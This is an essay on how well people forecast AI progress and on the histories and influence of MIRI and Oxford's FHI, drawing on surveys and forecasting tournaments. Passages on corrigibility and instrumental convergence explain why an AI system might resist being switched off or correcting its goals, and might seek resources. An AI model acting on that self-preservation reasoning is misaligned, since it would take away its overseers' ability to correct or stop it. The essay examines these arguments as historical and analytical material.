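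Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance of it by 2036. It appeared in August, three months before ChatGPT, so she was not just following the shift in opinion that ChatGPT caused. One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had kept her original date respectable, since Cotra attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had so little research to choose from when she estimated the number that turned out to be wrong.

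Yudkowsky had argued at the time that the whole method was unsound. He also expected AI sooner, because if existing techniques were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander concludes that he was right about the date, though existing techniques turned out to be enough. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher on Cotra. It argues that letting models compute for longer before they answer was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, so he forecast better, and that her report probably made effective altruists' policies worse. The essay does not name a policy that the report changed. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for five years when Cotra's report appeared, so the estimate cannot explain its first grants. If it influenced later ones, it would have favoured slower investments such as training students, which are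 more attractive if powerful AI is 30 years away.

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made a riskier forecast in "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that described each year from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Kokotajlo's prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Excitement builds through 2023, and revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | Right |
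| The United States and China fight over chips in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | Wrong: it got worse, and the factories were late |
| By 2025, developers care less about size and more about letting models work for longer, in teams | Largely right |
| Useful agents come from training language models on games such as *Diplomacy* | Wrong: companies used coding, mathematics and web research |
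| AI propaganda splits the internet into rival political camps by 2026 | Wrong, at least on that scale |
| AI assistants arrive in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right about assistants, too low on users |

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the first three years. It counts 19 as fully correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. The fully correct share falls from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before. One reader assigned these grades, with no rival forecast for comparison, and some predictions may have been easy. But few people in 2021 were describing teams of AI agents. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned from one obvious next step to another, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

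### How other forecasters did

A record like this is more informative when compared with the records of people who knew the field or were good at forecasting in general. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together 169 participants from both groups. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in short-term forecasting contests. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

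By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do) or similar milestones. The percentages show the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
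| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same rapid progress lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture. Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Much of what Cotra did was extrapolate a trend, which requires a willingness to accept the result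 but no special insight into AI.

An earlier contest gave a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The specialists improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

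Forecasts for 2025 were better. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, and the best system reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 62% and the result was 82%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

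People who expected rapid AI progress in 2021 and 2022 were closer to the truth than those with moderate expectations, but by 2025 the typical forecaster in Epoch AI's survey had nearly caught up.

### When a bold success is a bad sign

Correctly predicting something extreme can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this result from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had "by far" the worst overall record, according to an interview about the study in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably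 Just Lucky* (2020).

All forecasters see noisy signals, and some overreact to them. In an invented example, five years in a hundred bring a boom. A cautious forecaster predicts a boom only when the signs are overwhelming, which happens in two years, and is right once. An excitable forecaster predicts a boom in 40 years and is right four times. The excitable forecaster is wrong in 37 years (36 false alarms and one missed boom), while the cautious one is wrong in five (one false alarm and four missed booms). If the two types are equally common, then on average four out of five people who called a given boom are excitable, so anyone who hires forecasters because they called the last boom will mostly hire the less accurate type.

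Yudkowsky foresaw powerful AI, but his early predictions included one enormous change after another, nanotechnology among them. Readers who remember only the AI prediction can overrate his foresight. Garfinkel made a similar point when he remarked that excessive confidence is one way to be early.

Habitual overreaction explains the others' records less well, because people prone to it should mostly predict more dramatic change than occurs. Cotra's largest error was to put transformative AI too late. By early March 2026 she wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that the software engineering predictions she had made on 14 January already looked "much too conservative". Kokotajlo has erred both ways. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, predicted progress that was too fast. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025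 Predictions*, his own team put real progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace. The team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. People who publish their misses and revise in both directions are not behaving like the analyst with the worst record.

There are still two reasons for caution. First, Denrell and Fang studied quantities that go up and down, so extreme forecasts soon prove wrong. AI has beaten expectations for years in a row, so someone who habitually makes extreme forecasts can be right repeatedly without being any better calibrated. As with a portfolio of AI grants, successes that all depend on one boom are weaker evidence of good judgment. Second, the examples of successful forecasters may be selective. Kokotajlo told Collier that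 some of the people who had been most right were like Shane Legg, who in the 2000s expected human-level AI in the late 2020s and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. He also mentioned people who had been too bullish, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called them a clear minority, which may be true, but he gave no count.

### From capabilities to danger

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the accuracy of tournament participants' short-run forecasts with their estimates of extinction and other long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The test was weak, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. But the result is not surprising, because a forecaster can correctly predict a model's mathematics score without knowing whether a more capable model would turn against people.

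Being right about AI progress leaves a very large disagreement about danger unsettled. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The researchers asked both sides to look for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. This tests beliefs about danger more directly than scoring them by benchmark results.

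The kind of AI people expected also matters, because the arguments for danger depended on it. Yudkowsky was right that machines would become very capable within a few decades, but he expected a small, hand-written program that would run on modest hardware and improve itself almost overnight. Companies instead trained huge networks on vast quantities of text, in public view and over several years. Cotra was right that progress would come from scale but wrong about the date. Kokotajlo was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, but he expected agents to learn from games.

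Garfinkel points out that the classic case for existential risk treated a sudden take-off, a jump from ordinary AI to overwhelming power, as its central premise. Gradual progress may let people notice and correct failures while AI systems are still weak, but after a sudden jump they might have no chance to recover from the first serious failure. By 2022 many researchers no longer found the arguments for a sudden jump compelling. Garfinkel thinks the gaps in those arguments should have kept confidence lower from the start, though he does not claim that the premise was false. Kokotajlo's team still expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do all of a company's programming, and that has not happened yet. The danger may also be real for reasons other than the original ones. But correctly forecasting AI capabilities cannot confirm an argument that assumed they would arrive in a different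 way.

Funding decisions depend more on how dangerous people think AI is than on how capable they expect it to become. A participant in the debate over Garfinkel's essay argued that preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone achieves little if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI doing so at 99.99%, which the participant guessed was about Yudkowsky's figure, should value pandemic prevention at one ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth. Someone who puts the chance below 50% should still value it at more than half. These two people could make the same forecast for every benchmark over the next ten years and still spend a foundation's budget completely differently.

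A correct view of the danger also does not determine the remedy. Legg expected human-level AI early and helped found a company to build it. Yudkowsky's institute, in its early years, also meant to create a superintelligence as fast as possible, because he thought nothing else could control nanotechnology in time. He later disowned his work from before 2003. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's main criticism of those plans was that they had overlooked how hard and how important it would be to make such a machine safe, a mistake that no forecast of its arrival date would have corrected.

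## MIRI: a research programme and a body of ideas

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Their early plan to build a superintelligence as fast as possible rested partly on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, writes in his 2024 strategy update that Yudkowsky dropped this assumption after looking into how to make such a mind safe, and that the institute changed course around 2003. Campos and Schiff date the change to 2005 in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, but they also misdate the opening of FHI and the publication of *Superintelligence*, so Bourgon's date is probably more accurate.

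From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build a community. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, and the group blog LessWrong grew up around them. Bourgon describes the aim as establishing communities and fields of inquiry concerned with existential risk and with solving problems in general. In 2013, MIRI shifted its main effort to mathematics.

### The research bet

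Muehlhauser (2015), then MIRI's executive director, set out the case for the mathematics in a guest article, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*. He described technical problems that people had to solve before they could build smarter-than-human AI that reliably served human interests. Because nobody knew how such a system would work inside, MIRI studied idealised agents, mathematical descriptions of a reasoner and its choices, hoping the results would be useful whatever engineers eventually built. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) listed the topics, including how an agent should model the world, make decisions, and handle uncertainty about logical facts.

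Yudkowsky gave a blunter version in conversation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) recalls suggesting to him at a 2011 conference that an AI would rebel against its constraints, as teenagers do. Yudkowsky replied that this was why people should not build a human-like AI, but should invent a completely different design, "such that one can prove things about it".

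One problem concerned an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The usual theory of rational choice treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sends in commands and watches what happens. A real AI would not be separate from its world in this way, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the difficulties that result. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so it cannot include every detail. The agent must also reason about itself as a physical object, whose parts could be modified and may work against each other.

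One puzzle shows how strange the difficulties become. A program has to choose between $5 and $10. It knows its own code and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It will then take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Since the program does not take the $10, the sentence about taking the $10 is true, and so is the whole statement.

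The program can work all this out beforehand, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Under Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the absurd proof exists, and a program that finds it before a more sensible proof will take the $5 without making a logical error. The player outside the video game avoids this problem because they don't have to prove anything about their own next move.

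MIRI's researchers took puzzles like this as a sign that people did not yet understand decision-making well enough to predict a machine much more capable than themselves. Critics doubted that this research was practical. The commenter who had met Yudkowsky in 2011 came to see MIRI's work on whether an agent can trust its own proofs as "self-defeating perfectionism", because engineers already prove useful things about complicated safety-critical software without a perfect guarantee. Campos and Schiff report another criticism, that only a minority of people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research and that their concepts might not fit real systems.

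### What became of it

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a newer programme that involved more engineering. Its researchers wanted foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method companies use to train today's neural networks through repeated small adjustments. They kept most of this work secret.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and they thought powerful AI might arrive before it could help.

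This announcement concerned only the programme of 2017, and the older research on idealised agents went on. MIRI singled out two examples from the year of the announcement. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without fixing in advance where the agent stops and its surroundings begin. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. But Bourgon later wrote that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

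A failed research programme may still have been a reasonable bet, and MIRI spent only a little over $7.4 million in 2020. But secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the 2017 programme was one. Outsiders can check MIRI's published mathematics, but they have little beyond the leaders' own account of why this programme seemed promising to them.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had begun to despair openly. On 1 April that year he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

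MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, putting policy and communication ahead of research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build the legal and technical means of halting it later. Bourgon says MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had turned out to be more receptive than its staff expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

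In explaining the change, Bourgon claims moderate success for MIRI's own communication, but he also names the release of ChatGPT and says that the public statements by Hinton and Bengio "seemed pivotal". He adds that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. The head of an organisation has good reason to present a success as planned, so his surprise is fairly good evidence that MIRI did not plan this one.

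Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the same update. She argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing decision makers inside AI companies than from regulation.

### What spread instead

Two terms associated with MIRI are now common in AI research. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. This willingness can't be taken for granted, because a system with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal if somebody switches it off, which gives it a reason to resist. "Corrigibility" was the title of one of six papers MIRI listed in support of its research agenda.

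Campos and Schiff write that researchers and policymakers still use both terms. Their evidence about policymakers is thin. They cite international workshops on AI safety and the American government's AI Safety Institute, which show that officials adopted the phrase "AI safety", but not that they use either of the two terms. Only some of MIRI's vocabulary spread. "Alignment" has largely replaced "Friendly AI", MIRI's first name for the problem. The commenter from the 2011 conference remembers alignment with human values as a minor theme that year and a very prominent one by 2016.

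The word "corrigibility" is also weak evidence of counterfactual impact, because engineers who needed a name for the problem would have found one without MIRI. Having the concept years before any AI could resist correction is a more substantial gain, though its value depends on what people did with the extra time.

MIRI's people also moved to other organizations. Muehlhauser left for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI in 2020, later joined Anthropic, and Shlegeris went from MIRI to Redwood Research, for which MIRI helped set up a shared office. Yudkowsky had also introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first investor, Peter Thiel. These moves are easy to verify, but they do not show what the people would have done without MIRI. Someone concerned about the dangers of AI in 2015 might have entered the field another way.

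The case for MIRI's wider influence rests mostly on testimony. Citation counts would miss much of this influence because MIRI's circle published so much on blogs. Surveys that ask researchers what brought them into the field capture more of it, but they depend on memory, and someone who names the Sequences might have entered the field through other influences anyway. Some of the testimony comes from opponents. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces an essay in which critics of the AI safety community call Yudkowsky its central figure. These critics have no wish to flatter him, but it helps their case to treat one of the community's most extreme positions as its standard one.

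Influence of this kind also has a downside. Campos and Schiff think the culture that grew up around MIRI is partly responsible for the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", in which most people share the same assumptions.

### Which choice earned the credit

| Period | MIRI's main effort | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI quickly | MIRI abandoned the goal |
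| About 2006–2012 | Essays and a community | LessWrong, the rationalists, future researchers |
| 2013–2016 | Mathematics of idealised agents | Papers and concepts, including corrigibility; a small team carried on |
| 2017–2020 | New, mostly secret research | Its leaders lost hope in it |
| From 2023 | Policy and communication | A bestseller, but no international halt |

MIRI thought its research of 2013 to 2020 was the work most likely to make AI safe, but the essays and the community later gained standing and the research did not. Praising MIRI's strategy as a whole therefore credits the research with what the writing achieved. A donor who made this mistake while trying to repeat MIRI's success might fund another secret mathematical programme, even though one man's essays are the better precedent.

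Progress in AI capabilities widened the gap between MIRI's ideas and its research programme. It made MIRI's warnings famous and raised the standing of its ideas, but it left less time for the research. It also made the research less likely to be used, because the progress came through gradient descent, which MIRI had tried to do without in its 2017 programme.

A defender can answer that the writing and the research were never fully separate. The paper on corrigibility came out of the research agenda, and some talented people presumably joined because there was hard mathematics to do. The research deserves some credit for this, but that doesn't show that this particular research was necessary. Hubinger's largest project in 2020 was an overview of 11 proposals for building safe AI, centred on approaches that use existing machine learning. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most such proposals,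 but they employed someone who studied them. A programme built around that work might have attracted people just as well.

### The attention of 2023

The community may have been MIRI's successful bet, but it was a community of specialists. Bourgon says that before 2023 MIRI mostly did research and spoke to technical audiences. The person who started the 2023 LessWrong discussion had read the site for at least ten years and asked why nobody had prepared to persuade everyone else. There had been time to train people for the media, write for ordinary readers and place allies in government.

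Several people defended the community in their replies. One saw "massive hindsight bias" in the question, since there were many possible futures and people could have prepared for the wrong one. Another noted that the field had been small, and doubted that computer scientists with no talent for publicity should have stopped their research to plan a media campaign that would become outdated every few years. A researcher at an AI company had expected concern to grow gradually, and had chosen to advise the people making important decisions. The researcher thought that plan had gone well, but that with more warning the community should have had some "huge asks" ready.

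Others had seen the attention coming. One researcher described moving from technical work to outreach in 2022, before ChatGPT, partly because well-connected people at a party were becoming anxious about AI. The researcher ran a competition for arguments about AI risk and began a textbook. This weakens the defence that criticism of decisions made in 2022 relies on hindsight, because at least one person acted on what was knowable then. It does little to support the original complaint that work should have started 10 or 15 years earlier.

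MIRI's expectations may explain its neglect of the public better than carelessness does. The questioner suggested that people who expected a sudden take-off would have seen little use in public opinion, because a frightened public would have no time to act. On that view, neglecting the public was sensible given the forecast, which has not come true so far. An organiser of volunteer projects offered the less flattering explanation that the community had many thinkers and few doers, and that the thinkers sometimes discouraged attempts to reach a broad audience.

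One reply rejected the complaint, arguing that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT and that "this is obviously because of the 20 years of groundwork" by rationalists and effective altruists. This is the most confident version of the vindication claim. Bourgon had more reason than most to call the connection obvious, but did not. The reply cited eminent signatories, sympathetic articles and British government money as evidence. The groundwork may well have helped with all of these, but they all came after ChatGPT, so they cannot separate the effect of the groundwork from the shock of ChatGPT's release.

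### The book and its first anniversary

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the main product of MIRI's turn to the public. It argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky defended the book's blunt tone in an interview with Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. He said it might put off some readers, but somebody had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds". According to MIRI, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

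A year later, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had more public standing than ever, but they did not sound as if they were winning. They marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck". In their account of the year, they reported that Congressman Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January and that an Anthropic model had the hacking ability of a nation state.

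The day before the anniversary, Soares (2026) published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an appeal arguing that the threat was real and that people had to act on the warning signs at once. In October he said that humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He had stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years earlier, so he was pessimistic before he became well known. The strategy has not yet worked by the measure MIRI chose in 2023, which was an international agreement to halt.

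MIRI kept trying to widen its audience. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign about extinction, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor posters in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the effort but complained that the video tells viewers extinction is bad, which they already believe, without explaining what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone.

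## FHI and the attention AI risk had before ChatGPT

MIRI found its audience through blogs, while Bostrom brought the same concern about AI to Oxford. By the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, that concern had attracted famous supporters and millions of pounds in funding, and was the subject of a bestselling book. Any estimate of how much the boom after ChatGPT added to the field's standing depends on how much standing it already had.

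### A three-year project at Oxford

FHI opened in 2005 with three years of funding. Campos and Schiff give the year as 2003, but FHI's first website dates from October 2005, and *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by FHI researcher Sandberg (2024), also gives 2005. The mistake may come from confusing FHI with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened at Oxford in 2003 and shared offices with FHI for years.

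FHI's work was not an obvious fit for a university, because academic funders like topics with a track record and a home discipline, and FHI's had neither. Its first money came from James Martin, a donor who had also paid for a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford. But an old university can accommodate unconventional research. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom asks "why not base it here?" and answers that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule".

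In return, FHI had to look like an ordinary research group. For the first few years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's minds and bodies. FHI produced 40 journal papers in about its first 20 months. Sandberg admits that the staff may have written a fair number of them to satisfy grants.

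AI became a main subject at FHI only around 2011. Two years earlier, Bostrom had started a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. Bostrom's move to Oxford should therefore be judged as a decision to work where he could follow a subject that grew unexpectedly, rather than as a plan to make AI risk famous.

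### The book, the letter and the money

*Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The physicist Stephen Hawking also warned about AI in 2014, in an article with Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The article appeared in the spring, months before the book, so it was not a result of the book's success. Its starting point was a new Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer. FHI may still have had some influence. Russell had given the keynote at a conference it hosted in 2013, and the article named FHI as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem.

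In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tegmark had co-founded, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. An open letter followed, and then Musk, who helped found OpenAI later that year, gave the charity $10 million. The charity spread most of the money over 37 research projects, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the first round of grants.

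Between 2015 and 2023, eminent people became willing to sign a much stronger claim about AI. The 2015 letter called research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, and a scientist could sign it without believing that AI might kill anyone. The statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), put the "risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

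Still, the subject was hardly obscure in between. Jan Leike, then finishing a doctorate in Australia, wrote in November 2016 that long-term worries about AI safety "have now entered the mainstream media". His thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits Yudkowsky and, "more importantly", Bostrom. Leike was not a detached observer. MIRI and FHI had both helped pay for his travel, and he later led alignment research at OpenAI. He also did not count articles, but he had no reason to invent the press coverage, which he described six years before ChatGPT.

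Other measures of standing had risen too. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and FHI staff gave evidence to the British Parliament. A British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, in a speech to the UN General Assembly, though he spoke during a pandemic, when officials had other reasons to think about catastrophe.

FHI's income rose even faster than its fame. Between 2005 and 2016, its main funders were the Martin School, a reinsurance company and private donors, who together gave a little over £4 million. In 2018, Open Philanthropy alone awarded it £13.3 million. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

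### What AI researchers thought

Being well known to newspaper readers is different from having standing among scientists. AI Impacts, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences, using nearly identical questions each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, and three of its five authors belonged to FHI.

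The second round is especially useful because of its timing. It ran from June to August 2022 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and Grace (2022) published the first results on 4 August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release. The third round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), took place about a year after the release.

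| | 2016 | Summer 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who put that chance at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of extinction, or similar permanent loss of power, from AI | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of the same because people cannot control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
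| Share who want society to give safety research higher priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

ChatGPT and the systems that followed it changed researchers' forecasts of when AI would beat people at everything. The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. Support for safety research rose by 21 points before ChatGPT but by only one point afterwards. Estimates of the danger did not rise, and the mean chance given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. By then AI Impacts had widened its survey invitations from two conferences to six publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the answers.

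The researchers had moved towards the field's position by the summer of 2022, so the boom can't explain that shift. But giving FHI all the credit would be a stretch. The question defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret, which many engineers want for ordinary reasons. AI also improved a lot between 2016 and 2022, even if the public hardly noticed.

The series also starts too late to show the effect of *Superintelligence*. By the spring of 2016, the book was almost two years old and Musk's money was already funding research. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier poll, from 2012 and 2013, but that poll does not fill the gap. The experts polled put the chance of a bad result at about one in three, but that figure combines "bad" with "extremely bad" outcomes.

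Respondents disagreed widely, so the famous 5% is not a consensus. In 2022 a quarter of them put the chance at zero, while almost half put it at 10% or more. Critics suspected that worried people had been more willing to reply, and a Scientific American article was titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the suspicion about who replied. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. The worry that people use "5%" to mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out" is harder to dismiss. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers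 asked. If 5% is partly a figure of speech, the median could stay the same while people's opinions changed.

In January 2024, newspapers ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, though the median researcher had given much the same answer in 2016. AI Impacts says the paper reporting that earlier survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. But by 2024 many more readers had used ChatGPT or a similar system, which made the estimate seem to matter.

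Researchers' views on policy may have changed later, and for other reasons. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain. If views did shift, they did so well after ChatGPT, when systems were far more capable and FHI had closed.

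FHI's ideas had also reached fewer researchers than its fame suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them worried least. This correlation could mean that FHI's arguments persuade people who hear them, or that people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

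### Turing, Good and the Terminator

People imagined machines turning on their makers long before FHI existed. In 1951 Alan Turing told an audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip humans, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer one, and so on. He then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer murders most of the crew. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* later brought the idea of hostile machines to far more people than any philosopher has reached.

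A sceptic can therefore argue that the ideas were already familiar to everyone, and that the alarm would have come as soon as computers could hold a conversation, regardless of who had worked at Oxford.

The ideas led to little for 50 years, which is odd if they were enough on their own. Leike writes that serious AI researchers had for decades avoided talking about research aimed at human-level AI, and that mostly "crackpots" had filled the void. But those decades also had no frightening AI, so the silence shows only that the ideas were not enough without impressive machines. The sceptic claims that old films and new machines were enough together, and nothing that happened before 2022 can refute that.

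The sceptic is probably right about the general public. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* and then uses ChatGPT can feel uneasy without reading any philosophy. The explanation works less well for scientists and officials. They had seen the same films, but the worry's resemblance to science fiction gave them a reason to dismiss it.

FHI's case for worrying about AI did not depend on a machine hating anyone. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. His instrumental convergence thesis extends the point behind corrigibility by arguing that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gain resources, as well as to avoid being switched off. Together, the two theses imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous unless its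 designers prevent it. Wiener and Good had made parts of this argument earlier, but they did not turn it into a subject that other people could study.

The argument came partly from outside FHI. Campos and Schiff write that Bostrom drew on more than a decade of mailing-list conversations with people from MIRI, and Sandberg says only that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way. FHI deserves clearer credit for making the topic respectable. Leike thought that Bostrom's careful book "gave the topic credibility". The ecologist Salvador Pueyo thought the whole discussion too technical and too comfortable with free markets. Yet in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) cited the recognised scholars who endorsed the idea, and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, to persuade readers that it was not fanciful.

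FHI was not the only possible source of academic respectability for AI risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, and Russell would have been a professor at Berkeley in any case. But FHI's administrator became the Cambridge centre's first executive director. Without FHI, academic interest in AI risk would probably have come some years later and from fewer places, and an earlier start can matter a great deal.

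### What was useful after 2022

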